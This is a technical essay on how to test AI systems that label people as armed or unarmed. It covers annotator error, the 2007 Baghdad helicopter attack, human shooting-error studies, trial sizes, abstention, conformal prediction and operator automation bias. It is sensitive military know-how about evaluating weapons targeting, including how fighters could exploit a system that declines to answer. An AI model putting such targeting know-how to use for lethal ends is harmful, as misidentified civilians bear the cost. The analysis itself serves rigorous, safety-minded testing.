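On a range, testers know what each person is carrying because they handed it out, and they can score the software against that. With video from a street or a battlefield, they often have to rely on *annotators*, people who watch the recording and label what they see. Annotators can make the same mistakes as the software, and when those mistakes are scored as correct, a bad system can look better than a good one.

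Suppose testers film 1,000 unarmed people and 100 armed people, many of them at long range. Three annotators label each person by majority vote. They label 80 of the unarmed people as armed and 20 of the armed people as unarmed. The panel therefore counts 940 people as unarmed and 160 as armed, but only 80 of those 160 are actually armed.

The table compares two systems. One makes no mistakes. The other repeats all the panel's mistakes and falsely labels 20 more unarmed people armed.

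| System | False armed labels, scored by staged truth | False armed labels, scored by panel | Missed weapons, scored by staged truth | Missed weapons, scored by panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 0% | 2.1% | 0% | 50% |
| Repeats the panel's mistakes | 10% | 2.1% | 20% | 0% |

A tester who trusted the panel would choose the second system. The panel thought 80 unarmed people were armed, so the perfect system, which correctly labels them unarmed, appears to miss half the weapons.

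A larger panel of annotators helps only if its members make different mistakes. Like combined detectors, annotators may all misclassify the same person, because a shovel that looks like a rifle to one will probably look like a rifle to the others.

Some testers drop the encounters on which annotators disagree, which removes the hardest cases. Suppose a system mislabels the person as armed in 100 of 1,000 encounters with unarmed people, and 90 of these errors are among 150 encounters on which annotators disagree. Dropping those 150 leaves ten errors in 850 encounters, so the measured error rate falls from 10% to 1.2% although the system has not improved.

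A panel is still useful for finding out whether the sensor data was good enough to tell armed people from unarmed people. Testers can show annotators the staged recordings without telling them what anyone carried, and record their votes alongside the ground truth. If the software mislabels a man with a hoe whom all the annotators label correctly, the developer needs to fix the software. If the annotators do no better than chance, the sensor or the distance is the more likely problem. Testers should still count both mistakes in the error rate, because the man with the hoe is in the same danger either way.

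When a scene was not staged and testers cannot be sure whether the person was armed, they can at least report the system's score under several rules for combining the panel's judgments, such as majority vote and unanimous agreement. If the scores differ greatly, they depend on the panel as much as on the software.

### The Baghdad attack of 12 July 2007

On 12 July 2007, the crews of two American Apache helicopters fired on a group of men in eastern Baghdad. They killed Namir Noor-Eldeen, a Reuters photographer, and later Saeed Chmagh, his driver. The case became widely known in 2010, when WikiLeaks published video from a helicopter's gun camera.

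*Gates said leaked military video of shooting in Iraq* (Farley, 2010), a PolitiFact fact-check, summarises the Army's investigation. The investigators counted 11 men in the street. Two had cameras with long lenses, at least one other had a rocket-propelled grenade (RPG) launcher, and another had a rifle. American ground troops, who had been under fire that morning, were less than 100 metres away. When Noor-Eldeen leaned round a corner to photograph them, a crew member mistook his lens for an RPG. The investigators wrote that Noor-Eldeen "gave every appearance of preparing to fire an RPG on U.S. soldiers".

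Investigators quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Military Investigation Matches What Is Seen On Baghdad Strike Tape* say the pilot looked at the gunner's picture, glanced outside and confirmed the threat. The two were a panel of two, but they were looking at the same image and the pilot already knew what the gunner thought, so their agreement was weak evidence.

The U.S. Army's *Investigation into Civilian Casualties Resulting from an Engagement on 12 July 2007* (2010) includes gun-camera stills that the investigators labeled after soldiers had recovered the camera and found Noor-Eldeen's photographs of an American vehicle on its memory card. The labels nevertheless read "possible cameras" and "probable telephoto lens". The investigators knew the answer from other evidence, but they did not claim that the image alone proved it.

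A test would treat each man as a separate encounter and score the label he received against what he was carrying.

| Person | Ground truth | Score if a system labels him armed |
|---|---|---|
| Noor-Eldeen, at the corner | Camera, confirmed by its photographs | False armed label |
| The other man the investigators listed with a camera | Camera | False armed label |
| Man with an RPG launcher | Launcher, according to the Army | Correct |
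| Man with a rifle | Rifle, according to the Army | Correct |
| The remaining seven men | Not established in the summary | Cannot be scored reliably |

The rate of false armed labels depends heavily on how the seven unresolved men are classified. Before firing, a crew member reported five or six men with AK-47s. If only the two men in the table had weapons, the crew wrongly labeled at least three of the nine unarmed men as armed, a rate of 33% or more. If three of the unresolved men also had rifles, the crew could have been right about five men and wrong only about Noor-Eldeen, one of six unarmed men, a rate of 17%.

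Even the launcher is somewhat disputed. According to Farley, the Army reported that ground troops found two RPGs, a launcher and a rifle where the men had stood, and an RPG round under one of the bodies. Glenn Greenwald, a journalist who criticised the attack, replied that outsiders could not verify the report. WikiLeaks staff thought the long object in the video might have been a camera tripod. The recovered weapons are stronger evidence than anyone's reading of the video, but the report of them comes from the force whose conduct was in question. On a test range, testers avoid this problem by having someone other than the developer keep the log.

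Minutes later, a van stopped to pick up the wounded Chmagh, and the crew fired on it, killing him and the driver and wounding two children inside. In the interview in *CENTCOM Releases Report on Apache Gun Camera Video From Iraq*, an investigator later told a pilot that the tape showed no weapons among the men at the van. The pilot replied that ground troops had reported a car moving insurgents around, so he had judged the men partly by what he thought they were doing. A weapon detector that labelled them all unarmed would have been correct, but he could not have used that label to determine whether they were rescuers or fighters. The crew did not notice the children, although the gun camera had recorded them. David Finkel, a journalist whom Farley quotes, noted that a viewer with hindsight can zoom in on the van and see them.

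The Christian Science Monitor's *Killings of Iraqi journalists* reports that investigators found the crews had identified armed men "with reasonable certainty" and complied with the law of war. The investigators judged whether the crews' belief was reasonable at the time, so a test that checks whether labels are true can still count Noor-Eldeen as falsely labeled armed. Greenwald and others dispute the legal finding, especially as it applies to the van.

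Reviewers can also disagree about whether a mistake was reasonable. In August 2005, American soldiers in Baghdad killed Waleed Khaled, a Reuters sound technician, and wounded a cameraman in the same car. CBS News reported that the Pentagon's inspector general found the soldiers had reasonably mistaken a camera for an RPG. A consultancy hired by Reuters concluded that nobody could legitimately have mistaken the men's actions for hostile intent (Reuters, 2006). Each reviewer worked for one of the parties. To label what the evidence could support, testers should recruit annotators with no stake in the answer and show them only what the sensor recorded.

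None of these incidents can give an error rate for soldiers, because nobody counted the cameras that they recognised correctly.

### How often do people get it wrong?

The best-known experiments on this question concern police shootings. In *The Police Officer's Dilemma* (2002), Joshua Correll and colleagues had volunteers play a video game. A Black or white man appeared against a street or park background, holding either a handgun or a harmless object, such as a phone or a wallet. The players pressed one button to shoot and another to hold fire.

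In the first experiment, players had 850 milliseconds to respond. They shot armed men faster if the men were Black and spared unarmed men faster if the men were white. When the researchers cut the limit to 630 milliseconds, the bias appeared in the errors. Players shot unarmed men more often if the men were Black and failed to shoot armed men more often if the men were white.

Most of these errors were reducible, because the objects were visible and a player with a few more seconds could have labelled them correctly. The results show that the human error rate depends on how long people have to decide, but they do not provide a general rate, because the researchers chose a time limit that would produce errors.

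In *Across the Thin Blue Line* (2007), Correll and colleagues compared police officers with members of the public and found that the officers were faster and more accurate. Both groups showed racial bias in their response times, but only the members of the public used a lower threshold for shooting Black men. A force that compares software with untrained volunteers would therefore be holding it to a lower standard than if it used trained personnel.

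Yara Mekawi and Konrad Bresin combined 42 studies of this kind in a 2015 meta-analysis. Participants were slightly quicker to shoot armed Black men than armed white men, by 0.13 standard deviations, and slightly slower to decide not to shoot unarmed Black men than unarmed white men, by 0.11. They also used a somewhat lower threshold for shooting Black men. In US states with permissive gun laws, participants shot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed white men. An average error rate can hide differences between groups, whether it is for people or software, so a fair comparison has to report both human and software error rates by group.

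Military data are less directly useful. *Quantifying Human Performance of a Dynamic Military Target Detection Task* (Turner, 1995) tested 12 people on infrared video from low-level flights towards military ground targets, at four ranges and under two combinations of weather and background clutter. People found fewer targets as the range increased, and the decline was steeper in humid air. At close range, they did better with less clutter.

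Psychologists usually report the probability of a false alarm when no target is present, while engineers who tested recognition software counted the total number of false alarms. Turner scored the human observers the engineers' way and found that the results closely matched a standard psychological measure, which made it possible to compare people and software on the same video. But the observers were looking for military targets, so the results do not show how often they would mistake a shovel for a rifle.

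The Army's Night Vision trial came closer, but its scores do not give a rate of false armed labels either, because they also include confusions between two kinds of armed soldier. A force that wants a human benchmark will have to measure it with trained operators, the sensor they would use in practice and a realistic time limit.

### A fixed limit or "no worse than people"

A buyer can require the software to keep its error rate below a fixed limit or to do at least as well as people. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, argues for comparing robots with soldiers in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He thinks robots could eventually behave better in war than soldiers do, though he does not expect them to behave perfectly.

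Arkin argues that a robot can hold its fire until it has better evidence because it does not need to protect itself. He adds that it feels no fear or anger and can combine information from more sensors than a person can follow. It can also avoid what he calls "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress ignore or distort information that conflicts with what they expect.

The Baghdad crews' behaviour fits this last description fairly well. In the interview, the pilot admitted that the situation had changed after the first attack and that he should have gone through the rules again. A detector that judged each man at the van separately would not have carried over the earlier belief that the group was hostile. But training can bias software too. If most people with long objects in its training images were armed, it will tend to classify long objects as rifles.

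Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, disputes Arkin's conclusion in *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012). He argues that robots cannot sense or understand people well enough to tell fighters from civilians, and that the law does not define a civilian in a way that a programmer could turn into code. His examples include children forced to carry empty rifles and insurgents burying their dead. Even if software labeled every rifle in both scenes correctly, those labels would not justify firing.

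This objection is strong against autonomous weapons and much weaker against a detector that only alerts a guard. Better accuracy does not answer it, because recognizing rifles more reliably does not reveal why someone has one. Arkin's argument applies best to errors caused by haste or fear, but only more data can remove errors caused by identical images.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow raised a different objection in *Killer Robots* (2007). A court can hold a soldier responsible for shooting an unarmed person, but it may be unfair to blame anyone for an autonomous weapon's mistake. This objection would apply even if soldiers and autonomous weapons had equal error rates. In *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Colijn and Podar (2025) doubt that classifiers will be reliable enough to deliver the promised precision, though they give no measured error rates for people or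 machines.

It also matters whether errors are shared. Soldiers make different mistakes, and one who mistakes a local hoe for a rifle can learn from a colleague who grew up on a farm, but every copy of the same software will make the same mistake. Two forces with equal average error rates could therefore face very different risks when they enter a farming district.

### How many encounters does a comparison take?

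To show that software is no worse than people, testers can run a *non-inferiority trial*, which medical researchers use to show that a new drug is not much worse than an old one. Testers first choose a margin, the largest increase in the error rate they would tolerate, because no finite trial can show that two rates are exactly equal.

Suppose people mislabel 10% of unarmed people in a difficult stratum as armed, and the buyer would tolerate up to 13% from the software. The margin m is 3 percentage points. The consumer's risk, the chance of accepting software that is 3 points worse, is 5%. The testers also want an 80% chance of accepting software that is exactly as good as people, which statisticians call 80% *power*. If p is the expected error rate of both, each group needs

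n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p) ÷ m²

encounters. With p at 10% and m at 0.03, this gives about 1,240 for the software and another 1,240 for the people. If the software's true rate were 8%, about 405 in each group would be enough.

The table compares this with other claims. All rows have a consumer's risk of 5%. The first four also have 80% power, while the last two allow no errors and so require software far better than the limit.

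| Claim about false armed labels | Encounters needed |
|---|---|
| At most 3 points worse than people who err 10% of the time, separate encounters | 1,240 for each group |
| The same claim, with people and software judging the same encounters | 690 shared |
| Below a fixed limit of 13%, if the true rate is 10% | 720 |
| At most 0.3 points worse than people who err 1% of the time, separate encounters | 13,600 for each group |
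| Below a fixed limit of 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Below a fixed limit of 0.01% | 29,956 |

Comparing the software with people can therefore take far fewer encounters than testing it against a very low fixed limit, but only because the comparison tolerates more errors. Testers could show that the software's error rate is below 13% with about 720 encounters and no human observers. Where people rarely make mistakes, a sensible margin is so small that the comparison takes longer than testing against most fixed limits.

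Testers need fewer encounters if people and software judge the same recordings. The difference between them then depends only on the encounters that one gets right and the other gets wrong. Testers would need 690 encounters if people and software each err 10% of the time and half of the errors are on the same encounters. At 40 encounters a day, this would take about 17 range days, compared with 62 for two separate groups of 1,240.

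The test needs enough human observers as well as enough encounters. If 12 observers, as in Turner's experiment, supplied all 1,240 judgements, each would make about 103. If the correlation between judgements by the same observer were 0.05, the design effect would be about 6, so the 1,240 judgements would provide only as much information as about 200 independent ones.

The comparison should also let people work as they do in practice. An analyst who is unsure can ask the drone pilot to fly closer or wait for the man to put down his bundle. If the analyst has to answer after two seconds in the trial, the result exaggerates his error rate and makes the software look better than it is. For a system that alerts an operator, the trial should compare operators who have the software with operators who don't.

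Even a fair comparison with trained people may set too low a standard. If they mislabel 10% of unarmed people at 600 metres, software with the same error rate would label 1,000 people as armed in a market of 10,000 unarmed people. Soldiers might avoid most of the harm by refusing to fire at that distance. An autonomous weapon that fired on every "armed" label would not avoid it, so matching the human error rate does not justify letting the weapon fire at that distance.

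A buyer can require the software both to meet a fixed error limit and to perform at least as well as people. The limit should be based on the harm that a false armed label could do in the planned use, and the software must meet it even if people cannot. The comparison with people prevents a force from replacing good observers with worse software that meets the limit. In strata where irreducible error makes the limit impossible to meet, the software should not make the decision.

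Testers have to compare every new version with human performance. If each version only has to come within 3 points of the previous one, three updates could raise the rate of false armed labels from 10% to 19% without failing a trial.

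## Does it help if the system may decline to answer?

A system that cannot tell a rifle from a shovel at 600 metres can decline to label the person and pass the case to an operator, which is called *abstention*. This can greatly reduce the system's false armed labels. But the operator still has to decide about the people the system declines to label, and testers have to check that it abstains in the right cases.

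Usually the software answers if its confidence score reaches a *rejection threshold* and declines otherwise. Chow showed in 1970 how to set the best threshold from the penalty for abstaining, according to *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026). Suppose a commander considers a false armed label 20 times as bad as passing a case to an operator, and a missed weapon ten times as bad. The system should then label a person armed only if the probability that he is armed is above 95%, label him unarmed only if it is below 10%, and otherwise decline. These limits apply to real probabilities, so a developer whose scores assume equal numbers of armed and unarmed people has to correct the scores for the base rate first.

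### Coverage and the error rate among answered cases

*Coverage* is the share of cases that the system answers. Raising the rejection threshold lowers coverage and normally lowers the error rate among answered cases. *Explicit Abstention Knobs* cites a 2017 experiment by Geifman and El-Yaniv on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When their network answered only 60% of the cases, its error rate on those cases fell to 2%. An answer counted as wrong if the correct label was not among the network's five best guesses.

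The table shows an imaginary system at three thresholds. It is tested on 10,000 people, 200 of whom carry something ambiguous. All 10,000 are unarmed, so every error is a false armed label.

| Threshold | Clear cases answered | Errors on clear cases | Ambiguous cases answered | Errors on ambiguous cases | Overall coverage | Error rate among answered cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,800 | 49 | 200 | 80 | 100% | 1.29% |
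| Moderate | 9,604 | 19 | 100 | 25 | 97% | 0.45% |
| Strict | 8,820 | 9 | 20 | 2 | 88% | 0.12% |

A *risk-coverage curve* plots the last column against coverage for every possible threshold. The moderate threshold looks excellent on this curve, with 97% coverage and an error rate below half a percent, even though the system declines half of the ambiguous cases and mislabels a quarter of the rest. Testers should therefore draw a separate curve for each stratum.

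Testers need separate curves of error rate against coverage for armed and unarmed people. If 5% of the people in view are armed, a system could decline to classify any of them, correctly label everyone else unarmed, and report 95% coverage with no errors even though it never identified an armed person.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real systems with an ideal one that is less confident in every wrong answer than in any correct one. The ideal version of the system in the table would eliminate all 129 errors by declining to classify only those 129 people. The real system declines to classify 1,160 people at the strict threshold and still makes 11 errors.

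Some of this gap comes from irreducible error. If a man with a rifle and a man with a shovel produce the same image, the software has to answer both cases or decline both. Another part comes from confidence scores that rank the cases badly. Developers often try to fix these scores by *recalibrating* them, for example by changing every 0.9 to 0.7 because only 70% of those answers were correct. Rabanser and Papernot show that this rarely helps, because the order usually stays the same. If the software gave a higher score to a tripod it mistook for a rifle than to a real rifle, it usually still will after recalibration.

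### How abstention changes the test

To bound the error rate among answered cases at 1%, testers need 299 answered cases without an error. If the system answers half of the cases in a stratum, they have to stage about 598 encounters, which takes 15 range days at 40 encounters a day. If it answers 10%, they need about 2,990 encounters and 75 days. They can keep staging encounters until the system has answered 299, as long as the decision to stop does not depend on whether the answers were correct.

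Counting declined cases as correct would make the test much weaker. Suppose a system answers 30 of 299 ambiguous encounters with unarmed people and gets all 30 right. The testers can say with 95% confidence that it falsely labels at most 1% of all unarmed people in that stratum as armed. But at the same confidence level, up to 9.5% of its answers could be wrong. A system that declined every case would also meet a 1% limit on false labels, so a buyer who sets such a limit should also set a minimum share of cases that the system must answer in each stratum.

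Trying many thresholds on the same encounters, like submitting the software repeatedly, gives a bad threshold more chances to pass by luck. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) corrects for this in an experiment with small photographs of ten kinds of object. It compares 315 combinations of method, threshold and sample size, and divides the 5% chance of a mistake equally among them. For a 1% limit, this correction raises the number of error-free answered cases needed from 299 to 871. Testers need fewer error-free cases if they choose the threshold on one set of encounters and test it on another.

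Gogulapati's network mislabelled about 7% of the photographs when it answered every time. With 1,000 labelled images for setting the threshold and a 5% limit on errors, the best method answered 84.8% of new images and got 2.05% of those wrong. With only 250 labelled images, two of the five methods found no threshold that could be proven to meet the limit, so they declined every image. The experiment used one network and only familiar kinds of image, so it provides little evidence about performance in a new place.

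### Confidently wrong on unfamiliar objects

A rejection threshold catches only the errors that the software makes with low confidence. Most classifiers divide a total score of 1 among the labels they were trained on. If an unfamiliar farm tool looks only slightly like a rifle but nothing like empty hands, the software may give "armed" nearly the whole score.

*Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers trained classifiers on some kinds of bird, aircraft and everyday object, and tested them on similar kinds that were not in the training data. The table covers the unfamiliar images that the classifier scored at 0.9 or higher. A good rejection rule would decline them all. The researchers' own method also checks whether an image resembles the training examples for the label the classifier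 chose.

| Images | Confidence threshold: unfamiliar images accepted | Confidence threshold: familiar images declined | New method: unfamiliar images accepted | New method: familiar images declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 44% | 24% | 20% | 41% |
| Aircraft | 87% | 48% | 7% | 70% |
| Everyday objects | 76% | 26% | 34% | 24% |

The new method accepted far fewer unfamiliar images, but it also declined to classify 70% of the familiar aircraft images. With a more capable network, the system accepted and correctly named 50% of familiar aircraft, up from 10%, but it also accepted 87% of confidently scored unfamiliar aircraft, up from 48%.

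These results show that high confidence is poor evidence that an object resembles anything in the software's training data. The percentages are not rates of false "armed" labels, however. In this experiment, any answer about an unfamiliar bird was wrong because the bird's name was not among the labels, whereas the software may correctly label an unfamiliar farm tool "unarmed".

Familiar objects can also be hard to classify in unfamiliar conditions. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, tested image classifiers on blurred, noisy and otherwise unusual images. Given one correct and one wrong answer picked at random, the three networks they highlight were more confident in the correct one about 83% to 85% of the time. An improved method that also checked whether the image was typical of the chosen label raised this by less than one percentage point. The researchers acknowledge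 that this method cannot catch an image that is typical of the wrong label. From a distance, a man aiming a long pipe may look exactly like a typical man with a rifle.

Testers therefore have to try the rejection rule on objects the developer has never used. Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio show how to do this for military radar in *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection* (2025). They trained networks to recognise ten kinds of target and reject three others, and kept further kinds back for the test. For a weapon detector, the developer might train with shovels and pipes while the testers hold back crutches and fishing rods.

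The test needs many kinds of held-back objects, because 299 encounters with crutches show only how the rule handles crutches. Even if the rule correctly handles all of 20 unfamiliar kinds picked at random, it could still fail on up to 14% of kinds.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* is a way of choosing the threshold so that the system's error rate has a mathematical guarantee. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, describes a version that works with any trained classifier. For an error level of 1%, testers could use it as follows:

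1. They record 999 *calibration* encounters that the developer did not use for training, and note who was armed.
2. For each encounter, they look up the score that the software gave to the correct label.
3. They sort these scores and take the tenth lowest as the cut-off.
4. For each new person, the system keeps every label whose score is at least as high as the cut-off.

The labels it keeps form the *prediction set*. Suppose the cut-off is 0.15. If the software gives a man 0.97 for "armed" and 0.03 for "unarmed", the set is {armed}. If it gives him 0.60 and 0.40, the set is {armed, unarmed}, so the system declines to choose. With a cut-off above 0.5, the set can also be empty, which an operator should treat as declining too.

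The method guarantees that the correct label will be missing from the set at most 1% of the time if the calibration encounters and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that they were equally likely to have come in any order. The score of the new person's correct label is then equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 scores. The system drops that label only if its score is among the ten lowest, which has a probability of 10 in 1,000.

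The argument does not depend on how the software works or how good it is. Poor software produces a low cut-off, so the system declines more often. But the guarantee does not carry over from a desert range to a farming district at harvest, because encounters in the two places are not exchangeable.

A 1% error level requires at least 99 calibration encounters. With 99, the cut-off is the lowest score, and a new score has a one in 100 chance of falling below it. With 98, that chance would be one in 99, slightly more than 1%, so the system would have to keep both labels every time.

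This method uses 99 encounters, fewer than the 299 of an acceptance test, but its guarantee is weaker. The 1% is an average over all the calibration samples testers might have drawn, and one sample of 99 can easily be unrepresentative. By Vovk's formulas, a system calibrated this way can have up to a 37% chance of a true error rate above 1%, and testers can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 3%. To be 95% confident that it is below 1%, they need 299 calibration encounters, with the lowest score as the cut-off.

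The guarantee also limits errors as a share of all cases, including those the system declines. If the system declines to classify 90% of people, up to 10% of its answers can be wrong without breaking a 1% guarantee.

### Guarantees for groups and individuals

If 5% of people are armed, a system could drop the correct label for 20% of them, make no errors on unarmed people, and still have an overall error rate of 1%. To prevent this, testers can calibrate each label separately, using one cut-off found from armed people and another from unarmed people. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains this method. A 1% error level for each label requires at least 99 calibration encounters with armed people and 99 with unarmed people. The guarantee then no longer depends on the share of people who are armed, and a buyer can set a stricter level for one error than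 for the other.

It is still an average within each label, so a system can meet it and still mislabel a large share of the people with ambiguous objects. Vovk's method also allows separate cut-offs for other categories, such as day and night or near and far, but the system must be able to determine a person's category when it classifies him. It can do this for distance and light, but testers cannot give it a separate cut-off for men with hoes if it cannot recognise a hoe.

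In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) asked what such guarantees can achieve without assumptions about the data. They give the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but never for those under 25. A patient wants a prediction that is reliable for people like him.

One remedy is to require the guarantee to hold for every group that makes up at least a certain share of the population, however the group is defined. The simplest way to do this is to multiply the permitted error rate by that share. For an error rate of at most 1% in every group that makes up at least 2% of the population, the overall rate is set at 0.02%, so that even if all the errors fell on one such group, they would affect at most 1% of it. This requires at least 4,999 calibration encounters and makes the system decline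 far more often. Barber and colleagues proved, for predictions of numbers such as blood pressure, that no method can do much better without further assumptions.

Guaranteeing a low error rate for every individual image is harder still. Vovk proved that if a method guarantees at most a 1% chance of error for each image, whatever the data look like, its prediction set must include each label at least 99% of the time. With two labels, the set must include both at least 98% of the time, so the system would decline to classify almost everyone. The proof applies to images that never recur exactly, which includes nearly all pictures of people. However many similar images the testers have collected, they cannot rule out that a new one is an exception.

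Barber and colleagues suggest guaranteeing coverage only for a limited class of groups, such as people similar to the person in question. For a weapon detector, those groups would be the strata used in testing. No statistical method can guarantee that the system will label a particular farmer correctly.

### What operators do with the labels

Each declined case takes an operator's time. At the moderate threshold in the earlier table, the system declines 296 of the 10,000 people. If each takes 20 seconds to check, checking them all takes about an hour and 40 minutes. At the strict threshold, it takes nearly six and a half hours. If all 10,000 people pass the camera in a ten-hour day, one operator could just about keep up, except at busy times.

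The operator also gets the hardest cases. If he mislabels 40% of the 180 ambiguous cases declined at the strict threshold, he adds 72 false armed labels to the system's 11. The total of 83 is lower than the original 129, but the combined error rate is still far above the 0.12% in the table. He can do much better if he gets information the software lacked, for example from a patrol.

Operators can also fail to correct the labels the system does give. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice described as coming from an AI or a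 human analyst, and could change their answer.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets followed the advice and switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. These are percentages of all these trials, including those in which the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it, based on the researchers' statistical model, was about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public. Both groups did not follow correct advice in about 45% of trials, but the study could not separate distrust of the AI from confidence in the first answer.

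Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much more deference. Their 135 participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilian allies. They then had to remember which symbol had marked one of the images. A robot then agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their answer 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%, little better than guessing.

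The difference probably depends largely on how sure people were. In the easier rounds of Kahn and colleagues' experiment, participants could check the aircraft against a guide. In the robot experiment, they had only a fading memory, and those who gave in had been less confident at the start than the others. Declined cases are more like the robot experiment, because their images tend to be unclear. The system should therefore not show the operator which label it rated more likely, at least until he has made his own judgement.

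Neither experiment tested experienced operators. Holbrook and colleagues say their task was not meant to model military procedures. According to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found automation bias and four did not, and the evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own work. Many of the other participants were online workers with little reason to check the machine's advice carefully.

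Too little trust can be just as deadly as too much. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

### Testing the operator and the system together

Testers cannot calculate the joint error rate from separate tests of the software and the operator. Suppose the system labels 44 unarmed people as armed, as it does at the moderate threshold, and an operator reviews each label. If he accepts wrong labels as often as the cadets followed wrong advice, about four of the 44 errors remain. If he defers to the system as often as the participants in the robot experiment did, about 26 remain. Testers could not use his accuracy without the system to predict which figure to expect.

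Abstention may lead operators to rely too much on the answers a system does give. A system that declines the hard cases is right nearly every time it answers, and Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors when a machine is consistently accurate. The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Soldiers who hear that a system has passed a strict acceptance test may therefore check its labels less carefully.

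Time pressure makes checking harder. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* argues that a fighter pilot who has to choose quickly from a drone's list of targets might overlook a civilian aircraft on it. The paper does not test this experimentally, but a range trial could, by giving operators a realistic stream of cases and measuring how their errors change as the stream speeds up.

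A joint trial should score the final decision about every role-player, including those the system declined to classify or did not detect. Few role-players should be armed, because operators who see a weapon every minute will stay more alert than they would in a quiet market.

Confident errors may be too rare for testers to see how operators react to them. If the system falsely labels one unarmed person in 1,000 as armed, a trial with 1,000 unarmed people will produce about one such label. Testers can insert more false labels, as long as they keep them infrequent and report the results separately. They should also remove some correct "armed" labels to see whether operators notice a weapon without an alert. The experiment by Kahn and colleagues could not measure whether operators miss weapons that the system fails to label.

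### When the system declines most cases

In a low-information setting, a cautious system may decline nearly everyone. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes an example with radar images of vehicles, using a test for unfamiliar images that should flag about 1% of familiar ones. On a related dataset with a wider range of viewing angles, the test flagged between 66% and 94% of the images, depending on the network and the settings. On average, the networks classified the vehicles in that dataset very well, so a system that declined every flagged image would have discarded many correct answers.

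If each person covers only ten pixels, the system may still be right to decline most cases, because a forced answer would hide from the operator how poor the evidence is. But the operator then has nearly as much work as without the system. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) makes a similar point about numerical predictions, where a guarantee is of little use if the predicted range is too wide to guide a decision.

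A commander may lower the threshold so that the system answers more often. The earlier error bound no longer applies, because the system now answers cases that it declined in the test. Testers would have to run the acceptance test again at the new threshold.

A force can measure coverage, or how often the system answers, in a new place without knowing who is armed. If the system declined to classify 3% of people on the range but declines 60% in a farming district, the range trial was probably a poor model of the district. However, a rate of 3% in the district would not show that the system works well there, because it could be mistaking local tools for rifles with high confidence.

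### "Do not engage" as the default

A buyer can require that a weapon never fire on a person the system has declined to label, unless an operator positively identifies him as a lawful target. This fits the rule in Additional Protocol I that soldiers must treat a person as a civilian when in doubt. If operators fall behind on declined cases, a weapon that holds its fire until someone approves will miss some fighters, while one that fires unless someone objects may kill people nobody has looked at.

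The default may also help operators resist bad advice. In the robot experiment, participants who first identified an image as showing allies were less likely to reverse their decision than those who first identified it as showing enemies. But this effect was small compared with that of the robot's disagreement, and the *Vincennes* crew shows that people under stress may override even a correct civilian label.

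Letting the system decline to answer can lead to more missed armed people. Suppose a system labels 60% of armed people as armed and 5% as unarmed, and declines to classify the other 35%. If operators correctly resolve every declined case, the system and its operators together miss 5% of armed people. If nobody resolves those cases and the weapon does not fire, they miss 40%, and some of those people may shoot at soldiers or civilians. A test report should give both figures.

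Opponents can also exploit what the system does when it declines to answer. Once fighters learn that the weapon does not fire in those cases, they only need to disguise their rifles well enough to make the system decline. A camera that alerts a guard would have a similar weakness if it sent no alert for declined cases, because the guard would then never look at the people whose rifles were best disguised. The camera should show the guard those cases as undecided.

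The default does not protect a farmer whom the system confidently labels armed. In the earlier table, the system still labels 11 unarmed people as armed at the strict threshold, and an autonomous weapon would treat them all as targets.

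## Can other evidence make up for too few trials?

A force usually has some evidence about a system before a range trial begins. The developer has tested it, another service may have tried it, and similar systems may have a record in the field. A plan that requires 299 error-free encounters does not use this evidence, but testers can include it through *Bayesian inference*. They start with a probability distribution for the unknown error rate, called the *prior*, and revise it as results come in. The revised distribution is called the *posterior*.

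### Adding an earlier trial to a new one

The most convenient prior for an error rate is the *beta distribution*, written Beta(a, b), which has a mean of a/(a + b). After k errors in n encounters, the posterior is

Beta(a + k, b + n − k).

Suppose testers begin with the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), which makes every error rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. In an earlier trial, the system falsely labelled one of 400 unarmed people as armed, so the distribution becomes Beta(2, 400). This gives a 95% probability that the rate is below 1.18%, which is too high a bound if the limit is 1%. The system then makes no errors in a new trial of 150 encounters. This changes the distribution to Beta(2, 550) and lowers the 95% bound to 0.86%. The new trial alone would have given a bound of about 2%.

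The calculation gives an old encounter the same weight as a new one, which is fair only if both trials used the same software and the same mix of people and conditions. The testers also need the results of every earlier trial, because a developer who passes on only the good ones can make the bound look much better than it is. They should keep a separate distribution for each stratum. *CUBICS* (2026) notes that Bayesian assessments of perception systems already allow the failure rate to vary with the conditions.

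### How much the prior matters when there are no errors

The table shows 95% upper bounds for four priors. The Jeffreys prior is a standard choice for testers who want to assume little.

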